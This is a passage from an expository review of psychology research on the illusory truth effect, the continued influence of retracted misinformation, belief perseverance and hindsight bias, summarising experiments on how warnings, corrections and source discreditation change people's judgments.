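Relying on ease is often sensible. People mostly try to say true things, and a true statement is more likely than a false one to reach a listener from several sources. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 statements in circulation are true, and that someone has already heard 40% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. They will recognize 280 true statements and 60 false ones, so a familiar statement has an 82% chance of being true, compared with 64% for an unfamiliar one. Someone who knows nothing else about the subject is therefore right to trust the familiar statement more.

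The cue is unreliable when someone repeats statements for reasons unrelated to their truth. An advertiser can pay for repetition, and an experimenter can repeat as many false statements as true ones. A warning then helps people recognize that some of the ease they feel comes from an irrelevant source. But ease feels much the same whether it comes from knowledge or from hearing the sentence ten minutes ago, so a warned person still has to guess how much of that ease to discount.

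*Illusory implications* contrasts this account with Gilbert's theory that people initially believe whatever they understand. If Gilbert is right, a repeated falsehood seems true because people believed it when they first read it and never finished rejecting it. The two theories predict different effects from telling people several times that a claim is false.

### The standard experiment

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate the truth of general-knowledge statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Over time, people's ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session and stayed about the same for new ones.

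Most later experiments have an exposure phase and a test phase. In the exposure phase, people read a list of true and false statements and do a task that doesn't involve judging truth, such as rating how interesting each statement is. In the test phase, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The illusory truth effect is the difference between their ratings of the old and new statements. Researchers usually choose statements that few people can check from memory, such as the claim that Pluto takes more than 200 years to orbit the Sun.

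*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports the effect in people aged from 5 to 80, and with trivia, news headlines, rumours, opinions and marketing claims. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts, with the largest increase at the second encounter.

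Psychologists have had little success finding out who resists the effect. Calio (2019), in *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion*, a German dissertation on whether the effect is stable and avoidable, reviews several studies in which intelligence and enjoyment of thinking made no difference. Calio then measured the effect twice in the same 166 people, about a week apart. In each session, nearly two-thirds of them rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, but the size of a person's effect in one session was almost uncorrelated with its size in the other (a correlation of 0.04). Perhaps nobody is consistently resistant, or one short session may measure individuals too imprecisely to tell.

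### When people know that the statement is false

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for false statements whose correct version people knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition could sway people only when they didn't know the answer. The experiment included statements that contradict common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Fazio and colleagues identified what people knew from other people's answers to the same questions and from a knowledge test at the end. They call the failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect".

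They then compared two models of how people reach a verdict. In the knowledge-conditional model, people consult their knowledge first. They have a probability K of finding the relevant fact in memory, in which case they answer correctly however easy the statement feels. If they don't find it, they have a probability F of relying on fluency and answering "true". Otherwise they guess, and say "true" with probability G. The fluency-conditional model reverses the first two steps, so that people search their memory only if they haven't already relied on fluency. The chance that someone calls a false statement true is:

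knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

In an invented example, people find the relevant fact 90% of the time when they know a subject and never when they don't. They rely on fluency for 20% of repeated statements and never for new ones. When they guess, they answer "true" half the time. The table shows how often they would answer "true" overall.

| Statement | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
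|---|---|---|---|
| True, subject known | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| False, subject known | 5% | 6% | 24% |
| True or false, subject unknown | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The models make different predictions only about false statements that people could have recognised as false. Repetition should barely affect judgments of these statements if people consult their knowledge first, but if they rely on fluency first, it should make them worse at telling true from false, as Schmidt and Heck explain in a paper summarised in the University of Marburg's *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (2024). Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better.

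In their first experiment, people took the knowledge test after the repetitions, and the repetitions could have changed their answers. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Even for Known Falsehoods*, therefore measured knowledge before the experiment began. Repetition still raised the truth ratings of false statements that contradicted what people knew.

Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer accept that this happens but dispute the explanation. In *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), they point out that the original knowledge-first model was faulty, because many combinations of F and G predict the same answers and researchers cannot tell from the data which is right. They also object to the assumption that people recognise a falsehood as easily as a truth. A true sentence closely matches the fact in memory, but someone who reads a false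 one has to recall the fact from a poorer cue and then notice the conflict.

Shechter and Klauer revised the knowledge-first model to allow for this and reanalysed seven sets of data from six papers, including both of Fazio's. After the revision, the two models fit the data about equally well. The earlier experiments could not distinguish between them, partly because many of the "known" falsehoods were not very well known. In the 2015 study, a false statement counted as known if 60% of people in a separate group had answered a question about it correctly.

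In a sharper test, Shechter and Klauer gave 198 people true statements, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods that almost anyone would reject. Repetition had the smallest effect on the absurd falsehoods (a *d* of 0.17, against 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements), whereas it should have affected them at full strength if fluency came first. The knowledge-first model fitted people's answers well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

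The results of their second experiment were less clear. Before each statement, 126 students in Germany read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one. For the false statement "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The hints made students much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition, which is hard to explain if knowledge comes first. The knowledge-first model again did better than its rival, but it did not fit these data either, according to the researchers' own statistical test.

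Even in the first experiment, repetition made absurd statements slightly more believable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, note that earlier evidence on implausible statements conflicts. They conclude from two datasets that the effect is usually larger when a statement is ambiguous. Knowledge therefore seems to protect people partially, and more so as they become surer of the facts.

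### Warning people about repetition

In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) told people about the effect and asked them to prevent it. In the first of two experiments, they advised warned participants to consider whether they had already seen each statement, but the warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders of the warning and questions to check that people had understood it. The effect became smaller but did not disappear. They found no sign of overcorrection.

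Calio, summarising the two experiments together, puts the effect among warned people at less than half its size among unwarned people. If that is roughly true of each experiment, the first warning may also have helped, and the experiment may have been too small to show it. Another possible explanation is that the first warning failed because people hadn't taken it in.

Calio's own experiment, with 167 people on a university campus in Düsseldorf, had a similar result. Just before the test phase, half of them were told about the effect and instructed to try to prevent it. All participants then classified each statement as true or false. The effect of repetition was 0.57 standard deviations in the unwarned group and 0.27 in the warned group, so about 47% of the effect remained despite the warning.

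Calio fitted a version of the fluency-first model to these answers. The warning made people less likely to rely on fluency, but did not change how often they used their knowledge or guessed "true". This pattern would be expected if people discounted fluency because they knew it had an irrelevant source, but the result depends on a model whose order of steps Shechter and Klauer dispute.

The warning helped most with easy false statements and hardly at all with difficult false ones. Calio did not report whether chance could explain this difference. One possible reason is that people who ignore a feeling of familiarity need some other basis for an answer, and people who know nothing about the subject don't have one.

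Warnings may work even better before people see the statements. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, noticed that many researchers unintentionally warn participants by telling them at the start that some of the statements are false. In three experiments, the effect of repetition was less than half as large with this warning as without it, and the difference remained three to six days later. Jalbert and colleagues conclude that the usual procedure makes researchers underestimate how strongly repetition affects people in everyday life, where false statements rarely come with a warning.

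Warnings have thus worked better against repetition than against arbitrary numbers. Three separate groups of researchers have used them to cut the illusory truth effect by about half or more. This may be partly because people who are told they have seen some of the statements before learn which answers to suspect and the direction of the bias, and they can often check the warning against their memory of the list.

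### Paying people, and asking them to check

Nadarevic and Aßfalg wondered whether their warned participants had not tried hard enough. Calio tested this by promising €30 to the ten people who classified the most statements correctly. The effect survived in the warned group, so Calio concluded that lack of motivation did not explain it. The test was weak because it had no unpaid comparison group and the prizes came to less than €2 per participant.

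Other ways of motivating people have done no better. In 1994, Boehm told half of his participants that they would have to justify their answers to a group of their peers, and found no effect on the illusion. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a Vanderbilt University study, 668 people rated false claims that contradicted common knowledge, and an instruction intended to motivate them did not reduce the effect of repetition. None of these studies used stakes as large as the month's income on offer in Nairobi, so a large payment might still help.

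How people judge a statement when they first see it seems to matter more. In two experiments, Dustin Calvillo and Thomas Smelter had 575 people rate news headlines for either interest or truthfulness. When participants later rated the accuracy of old and new headlines, only those who had first rated interest found the old ones more accurate. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes another study, published in *Cognition*, that recommends checking claims against one's own knowledge, as a fact-checker would. Bell and colleagues (2025) presented product claims among material that was either 20% or 60% advertising. In both conditions, repetition made claims seem truer, but not when people focused on accuracy.

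These results may not last. In Hasher and colleagues' original experiment, people rated the truth of every statement from the first session onwards, and the effect still appeared two weeks later. Calio found the same with 116 students who rated the truth of statements in weekly sessions. People who rate the same headline twice within an hour may remember their first rating and repeat it, much as LeBoeuf and Shafir's students seem to have repeated their first choice in the disease problem. After a week or two they have probably forgotten the rating, but the statement still feels familiar.

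### Telling people repeatedly that a claim is false

If familiarity outlasts people's memory of what they decided about a claim, it might also outlast a correction. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, using health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". Each claim appeared on a screen for five seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false". All the claims were actually true, because the researchers worried about misleading people on medical matters. People saw some claims once and others three times, and later said whether each claim was true, false or new to them. The participants were 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. Half of each group took the test after 30 minutes and half after three days.

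After 30 minutes, repetition helped the older adults. They misremembered 28% of the "false" claims as true if they had seen them once and 17% if they had seen them three times. After three days, they misremembered 28% of the claims seen once and 40% of those seen three times. Repetition still helped the younger adults after three days, when they misremembered 24% of the claims seen once and 14% of those seen three times.

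Skurnik and colleagues think this happens because seeing a claim three times strengthens both the feeling of familiarity and the memory of the word "false", but in older adults the memory of the word fades faster than the familiarity. They argue that the result counts against Gilbert's theory. If people reject a falsehood by attaching a mental tag to it, three chances to attach the tag should help both after 30 minutes and after three days.

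In a second experiment, some people saw a claim twice with question marks in place of a verdict and learned only on the third showing that it was false. Twenty minutes later, the older adults called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of those they had seen only once, with the label. They found it harder to discredit a claim that was already familiar.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. Only 16 older adults took the three-day test, and the rise from 28% to 40% was just large enough to be statistically significant. The design also cannot show that warning people about a claim is worse than not mentioning it. Participants could answer "new" for claims they had not seen, so the study did not measure how likely they were to believe those claims without exposure.

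Later research gives better evidence that corrections fade than that repeating them does harm. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) found that adults over 65 were worse at continuing to believe a myth was false after reading a correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested directly whether corrections can backfire by making a new falsehood familiar. In three experiments with a week's delay, people who had read corrections were, overall, no more likely to believe the false claims than people who had never seen the claims.

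An older study points the other way. Calio, Brown and Nix (1996) told people which statements were false. A week later, people rated those statements as less true than new false ones, but a month later they rated them as more true. A single warning can therefore wear off until only the familiarity remains. However, the advice to avoid repeating a falsehood when correcting it has not held up.

### Rhyme, legibility and jargon

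Rhyme, like repetition, can make a sentence easier to process. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) compared unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", with versions that kept the meaning but not the rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People judged the rhyming versions more accurate as descriptions of human behaviour. But when asked to judge the claims and ignore the poetic quality, people gave the two versions similar ratings.

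No warning about repetition has worked as well, plausibly because readers can see a rhyme on the page and so know why the sentence is easy to read, whereas nothing in a repeated sentence shows that its familiarity comes from an earlier exposure rather than from knowledge. Still, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an equivalence test, so the instruction may not have removed the whole effect.

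Ease of reading influences judgments of truth less reliably than repetition does. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge statements true if the text stood out clearly from its background. Later attempts to change truth ratings in this way have had mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*.

If fluency is all that matters, jargon should make a text less convincing, because it makes the text harder to read. Daniel Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that readers judged a text's author less intelligent when the words were needlessly long or the font was hard to read. But when the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, readers overcorrected for it and judged the author more intelligent. Like the students who heard a speech through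 static, they had to guess how much to correct.

Technical language can also impress people who can't evaluate it. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people explanations of psychological findings, some good and some circular, and added irrelevant statements about the brain to half of them. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, especially the bad ones, but neuroscience experts did not. Kimmo Eriksson (2012) added a meaningless equation to the summary of a research paper. Readers with degrees in the humanities or social sciences tended to rate the research more highly with the equation, while readers trained in mathematics or science did not.

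Fluency cannot explain these two results, since an equation doesn't make a summary easier to read. Readers probably took the technical material as a sign that the writer knew the subject, which is reasonable when writers include it for good reasons. Neither experiment warned readers that the material might be irrelevant. A general warning might not help much, because a non-expert who distrusts jargon still can't tell which parts of an explanation depend on it. The experts could see without a warning that the added sentences explained nothing.

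## Retracted claims that go on shaping conclusions

In Skurnik's experiment, older adults called false claims true because they had forgotten that the claims were labeled false. The continued influence effect also occurs in people who remember the retraction, so forgetting does not explain it.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave American psychology students a booklet of short messages about a warehouse fire and asked them to read it like a newspaper. The fire might have started with a short circuit in a closet. Some students read that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, then read in a later message that it had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

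The students then answered open questions about what they remembered and what they thought had happened. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but those who had read about the paint and gas were much more likely to refer to them (*d* = 1.52). They might say that the materials had made the fire so intense, or that the insurer could refuse to pay because the company had been negligent.

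Johnson and Seifert found that students relied on a false claim as much when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. They were testing a theory of the time, that people draw many conclusions from a false claim before it is corrected and then fail to find them all. The students who were corrected immediately had little time to draw any.

The effect first reported was probably too large. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the false report of paint and gas. Those who had read the report gave these answers 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 in the control group (*d* = 0.69, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 1.29). The control group's score is about what people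 would give if they spread their points evenly, so some mentions of paint are guesses unrelated to the false report.

An earlier online version by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers found no difference between the groups. Its control group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, so the denial introduced the idea. Connor Desai and Reimers thought this might be why both groups mentioned it. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction may have worked, since readers had to spend at least ten seconds on each message.

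### A gap in the story or a missing tag

One explanation for why retracted claims go on shaping conclusions is that readers build a mental model of an event in which the parts explain each other. In a story about a fire, for example, stored paint explains the smoke and the explosions. A retraction removes the cause without supplying another, and people seem to prefer a partly wrong account to an incomplete one.

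If this is right, a retraction should work better when it comes with a different cause, such as evidence of arson. Johnson and Seifert found that it did, and several later teams found the same. But the story has to supply the new cause. When Johnson and Seifert later asked readers to think of other causes themselves, the readers did so easily but relied on the withdrawn cause as much as before.

The other main explanation is that readers store both the claim and the retraction but sometimes retrieve only the claim. A question about explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, but remembering that the report was wrong takes a deliberate search, which people may skip or fail. The error can therefore occur when people answer a question, whereas in Gilbert's model they fail to reject the claim as they read it. If so, prompting people to check their memory should help even if nobody offers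 them a new cause.

### Warnings and replacement facts

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang compared a warning with a replacement fact in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010). They gave 125 Australian students a story about a minibus crash in which police first said the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. In four of the five groups, the police later said the passengers were not elderly. The students then answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get uninjured passengers out of the bus, and a scorer counted references to old age or frailty.

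Some students read a general warning beforehand that the media sometimes publish information without checking it. Others read a specific warning that people go on relying on information after its retraction, as with the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or jurors who use evidence they have been told to disregard. Another group had no warning, but the retraction gave them an alternative by saying that the passengers were college hockey players. In a second experiment, with 92 students, one group received both the specific warning and the alternative.

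| What students read | References to old age | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 | 1 |
| Retraction only | 4.04 | 0.80 |
| Retraction and general warning | 3.36 | 0.66 |
| Retraction and specific warning | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| Retraction and alternative | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Retraction, specific warning and alternative | 1.04 | 0.22 |

The shares rest on the assumption that people who had never heard of elderly passengers would make no references to old age. A group in the second experiment who read about hockey players throughout made none. But readers who knew nothing about the passengers might have made a few, because the story describes people struggling to climb an embankment. If they had averaged one, the share after the specific warning would be 0.28 instead of 0.42. The last row compares the group with a group from the second experiment that received no retraction, which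 averaged 4.64.

The retraction alone did not significantly reduce references to the retracted claim, and adding the general warning did not significantly help. With 25 students in each group, these results don't show that the measures have no effect. The general warning made a significant difference among students who remembered the retraction. Combining the specific warning with the alternative worked significantly better than the retraction alone.

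The specific warning included a description of the effect and a request to answer "without relying on any outdated information", and part of its benefit may come from that request. The warning does not seem to have made students more cautious in general, because warned students wrote about as much as the others and remembered as many facts.

The gap theory doesn't easily explain why a warning that supplies no new cause worked about as well as one that does. But even when given both a new cause and a warning, 17 of 42 students still referred to old age at least once. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang think that the old and new versions coexist in memory. On their account, a specific warning helps people tag the old version as wrong when they read the retraction, and makes them check for the tag when they answer.

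A warned reader of the crash story knows exactly what to leave out, unlike a student warned about an ID number. A claim can still be hard to leave out when its effects are indirect. In a 1990 study by Schul and Manzury, mock jurors ignored invalid testimony when deciding whether a defendant was guilty, but not when judging how aggressive he was.

### Beliefs that outlive a debriefing

People can also go on believing a false claim about themselves after it is retracted. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then told some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. The experimenters later explained that they had decided the scores in advance and at random. Even so, people given high scores rated both their performance and their likely future performance higher than people given low scores did.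 Observers who had watched both the scoring and the debriefing made the same mistake.

This is called belief perseverance, and one explanation is that people think of reasons for a result as soon as they hear it. Someone with a score of 24 may remember being a good listener or having read many novels. The debriefing discredits the score, but those memories are real and still seem to show a talent for judging people. Anderson, Lepper and Ross reported a similar result in 1980. They gave people invented case histories suggesting that either cautious people or risk-takers make better firefighters. Many still believed in the relationship after they learned that the cases were fictitious, particularly if they had written down an explanation for it.

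Ross, Lepper and Hubbard also tried "process debriefing", in which the experimenter explained belief perseverance and how it might affect the person. This generally eliminated people's false impressions of their own ability. Like the specific warning in the minibus study, it told people both that there had been an error and how the error could survive correction. The Ross study is old and small, so a modest remaining effect could have gone undetected.

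### Average effects across studies

Researchers agree that corrections work better than saying nothing but disagree about how much of the misinformation's influence remains afterward. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The average remaining effect was barely significant, with a correlation of 0.05 in size (a *d* of about 0.1). A 2017 meta-analysis of 52 effects had estimated a *d* between 0.75 and 1.06, at least seven times as large. The two meta-analyses must have included quite different experiments, and neither average is much use for predicting how well a particular correction will work.

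According to Walter and Tukachinsky, corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview and come from the source of the misinformation. They work less well when the original source was credible, when people heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. The finding on delay conflicts with Johnson and Seifert's result and some more recent experiments, so the effect of delay may depend on the material.

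A dispute about scientific misinformation shows how easily readers can misunderstand such averages. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. Their measure combined the drop in belief after a correction, counted as positive, with the belief that remained above the level of people who had never met the claim, counted as negative. A score of zero meant that the correction had removed as much of the added belief as it left, a remaining share of roughly 0.5. The average was 0.19, not significantly different from zero.

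Critics led by Butler objected to combining the two effects and said that other researchers were citing the result as evidence that corrections barely work. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they never claimed this. The effect of corrections alone was a *d* of 0.39, with a confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.50. They also defend the combined measure, partly because the two kinds of study seem to have opposite publication biases. Correction studies that found weak effects appear to be missing from the literature, as do persistence studies that found little persistence. They suggest that researchers avoid publishing when they fail to find the effect they study.

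### Correcting before or after the claim

Corrections can also be given before people encounter the misinformation, but the evidence on whether this works better than correcting it afterward is mixed. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis of 65 effects, found that rebuttals reduced belief more than forewarnings did (correlations of 0.38 and 0.16). But only six of the effects came from interventions given in advance, and those studies may have differed from the others in many ways.

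Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, therefore varied when people read the same refutation. Their 735 American participants read an article about fair trade. One version claimed that middlemen kept up to 95% of the extra money shoppers pay. Another only hinted at this, by asking who benefits most and mentioning an acquaintance in the business who had bought several houses. Some participants also read the refutation, either before or after the article. It cited a large study of producers and explained in detail how anecdotes and fake experts can mislead.

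Participants then answered questions about fair trade by dividing points among possible answers, some of which fitted the misinformation. The table shows what share of the article's effect on these answers remained, calculated from the effect sizes that Tay and colleagues report.

| Article | Refutation before | Refutation after |
|---|---|---|
| False claim stated outright | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| False claim only implied | 0.39 | 0.19 |

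Correcting afterwards had no statistically significant advantage on this measure, but it did when participants wrote a social media post about fair trade. Tay and colleagues had expected the hints to be harder to correct than the outright claim, because hints contain no false sentence for a refutation to contradict. They found no sign of this, perhaps because their refutation named the false conclusion itself.

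Other direct comparisons have produced conflicting results. Jolley and Douglas (2017) found that arguments against vaccine misinformation worked only when people read them before the misinformation. Brashier and colleagues (2021) found that labelling headlines as false helped more when the label came afterwards. What people learn in advance may matter as much as the timing. The specific warning in the minibus study explained how memory goes wrong and did not mention the passengers, so it could apply to any story. A refutation in advance helps only with the claims or techniques it covers.

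### Attacking the source

A critic can say that a claim's source is unreliable instead of contradicting the claim. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), 292 people read five invented news articles. In one, a health researcher said that a blood pressure drug also relieved menopause symptoms. Depending on the condition, a gynaecologist then said that this was false, that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's manufacturer, or both. Participants then rated statements, such as one about whether health insurance should cover the drug for these symptoms, and their ratings were used to score their reliance on the claim from 0 to 10.

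| What followed the claim | Reliance on the claim | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.87 | 1 |
| Conflict of interest | 5.17 | 0.38 |
| Correction | 4.62 | 0.18 |
| Both | 4.17 | 0.02 |
| Control (no claim) | 4.11 | – |

People who got both criticisms did not differ significantly from the control group, which is rare in this field. Ecker and colleagues caution that the false claims were plausible, so the control group was already inclined to agree with them. The criticisms also came immediately after the claim, with an instruction to disregard it, so even the attack on the source included something close to a retraction.

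A second experiment, with 564 people, tested attacks on the source without a correction. The attacks cited either a conflict of interest or a history of false claims, and the source was either a person or a media outlet. Between 30% and 44% of the claim's effect remained in the four conditions. A poor track record did more damage to a person than to an outlet.

Personal attacks on a source do not always reduce belief in its claims. In a 2018 study by Barnes and colleagues, accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest or past fraud reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims directly. Calling the scientist sloppy, or mentioning a degree from a university with low standards, had no effect. A 2023 study of vaccine misinformation found that discrediting its sources did not reduce people's misperceptions.

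### When continued reliance is reasonable

A researcher with a conflict of interest may still be right, so giving the claim a little weight after learning about the funding is not necessarily a mistake. Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Madsen extended this argument to retractions in 2020. A retraction is another report and may also be wrong. Readers who hear from one source that the closet contained paint, and from another that it was empty, have to weigh conflicting testimony.

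Suppose a warehouse closet has a 10% chance of containing paint, and investigators report paint in 80% of cases where there is some and in 10% of cases where there is none. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a report raises the chance of paint to 47%. If the investigators later withdraw 90% of their false reports and 20% of their true ones, the chance of paint after a withdrawal is about 16%. A reader who has heard both the report and the withdrawal should therefore think paint somewhat more likely than a reader who has heard neither.

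The chance would return to 10% only if the retraction were as strong as the report. In this example, the report multiplies the odds of paint by eight, but the retraction divides them by only four and a half. Readers might reasonably doubt a retraction that gives no reason or comes from someone with an interest in the matter. On this view, the continued influence effect can come from sound reasoning about sources of varying reliability, and the control group is the wrong standard for judging it.

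Connor Desai and colleagues tested whether continued reliance on a retracted claim can be rational by asking 101 people how reliable they thought each source was. On average, people held the assumptions under which some continued reliance is rational. They kept relying on the retracted claim, as in earlier studies, and lowered their opinion of sources that contradicted each other. Other studies have found that corrections work better when they come from a trustworthy source or when people have reason to distrust the original one, which also fits the rational account. The account also explains why corrections work well when a source withdraws its own claim, since no testimony for the claim remains.

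Other experiments fit less well with the argument that readers doubt a retraction because it doesn't explain why anyone reported the claim. In 2023, Connor Desai and Reimers showed 365 people the warehouse story as a series of social media posts from a news outlet. Corrections that explained the false report as a lie or an honest error reduced references to it no more than a plain correction did.

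Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang asked 17 of the students who had received both the warning and the alternative whether they believed the correction. Ten believed it and seven had doubts. The doubters made an average of 1.29 references to old age and the believers 1.30. If doubt about the correction explained the continued references, as the rational account holds, the doubters should have made more. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the result doesn't support that explanation.

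The specific warning is also a problem for the rational account. The warning contained no information about the crash, so it should not have changed a careful reader's estimate of who was on the bus. Yet students who read it referred to old age about half as often as students who had only the retraction. Some defenders of this account might reply that the warning showed students how the experimenter wanted them to answer.

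Belief perseverance is the hardest case to defend as reasonable. A score that the experimenter chose at random is no evidence of a talent for spotting fake suicide notes, so anyone who believed the debriefing should have gone back to their earlier opinion of themselves. Jurors who use inadmissible evidence are breaking a rule, but they may be reasoning well about what happened, because courts sometimes exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as an illegal search.

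When Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen looked at individuals, they found that many held assumptions that would make continued reliance on a retracted claim rational, but very few changed their beliefs by the amount Bayes' rule required. The average belief may therefore be defensible even though most readers give a retracted claim too much or too little weight.

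## Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge under warnings

This section is about the effects of true information, which a critic cannot refute as they could a false claim. For example, an expert witness who knows that a patient had a tumour may have to decide whether a doctor should have spotted it on an early scan. Because the witness's knowledge is correct, the witness can only try to set it aside.

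Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was or how well they predicted it. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty people have in judging what others who lack their knowledge would think. In hindsight bias, the less informed person is often their own earlier self.

### Answering as if the outcome were unknown

Baruch Fischhoff reported the first experiments on hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes, which for the campaign were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students read only the description, while others also read a final sentence stating which outcome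 had happened. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the description.

Fischhoff tested all four outcomes, so most of the students who read an outcome read a false one, though they had no reason to doubt it. On average, students who read an outcome rated it about 10.8 percentage points more likely than students who read none. In one group, students who didn't know how the campaign ended gave the British a 34% chance of winning, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Reading an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, but students who read of a Gurkha victory did not.

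These students had not necessarily made a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff points out that someone might know of four near-identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, that person may reasonably put the Gurkhas' chances above 50%.

His next experiment removed this defence. He gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". In another experiment with 94 students, those who had read an outcome had to guess the answers of students at other universities who had not read one.

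| What students had to estimate | Extra probability given to the reported outcome | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of each outcome | 10.8 points | 1 |
| What they would have said without knowing the outcome | 9.2 points | 0.85 |
| What other students, who did not know it, had said | 8.7 points | 0.81 |

Neither instruction reduced the effect significantly. The shares are rough, because they compare separate experiments with different students. Students who tried to ignore the outcome overrated it by only about 1 point on average for the Nepal campaign, but by about 12 for the other three events. Fischhoff could see no reason for this difference except sampling error.

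Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts. Two failed, including one by Seda and colleagues (2025). The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

### Telling people about the bias

Fischhoff's students had to ignore the outcome, but he had not warned them that people find this hard. He gave this warning in a later experiment, which he described in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976) and published in a journal the following year. It used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. In an earlier round, people who had not seen the correct answer, "Chinese", gave it an average probability of 13%. People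 who had seen it thought they would have given it a probability of 32%.

To test warnings, Fischhoff showed 27 questions, with the correct answers circled, to 109 paid volunteers and asked them to respond as they would have without seeing the answers. One group got no further instructions. Another read that their responses were extremely important and that they should give the task as much attention as they could.

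The remaining group read a full description of the bias. It explained that people exaggerate how much they would have known, and gave an example in which people who had seen the answer thought they would have rated it 60% likely, while people who had not seen it rated it 50%. It suggested thinking of reasons for the wrong answer and warned against overcorrecting.

| What people saw | Average probability given to the correct answer | Remaining share |
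|---|---|---|
| The question only | 52.6% | – |
| The answer | 62.2% | 1 |
| The answer and a request to try hard | 61.8% | 0.96 |
| The answer and a description of the bias | 63.1% | 1.09 |

The people who knew about the bias were, if anything, slightly more biased than those who did not. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign of one in the averages.

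This warning met more of Wilson and Brekke's conditions than any of the warnings about ID numbers did. People knew that the bias existed, which way it went and roughly how large it had been in one case, and they had been asked to avoid it. They probably lacked control, another of the conditions. Fischhoff thinks that people who hear an answer immediately fit it into what else they know about the subject, reinterpreting some facts and finding that others now support the answer. Because this happens without effort, they don't notice it and can't easily reverse it.

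Some of the bias Fischhoff measured may come from a reasonable inference. People's guesses are usually better than chance, so someone who learns that Aladdin was Chinese may suppose that they would have leaned that way. The inference fails on questions that mislead most people, which Fischhoff deliberately included. It also doesn't explain why people made the same error after reading a description of it.

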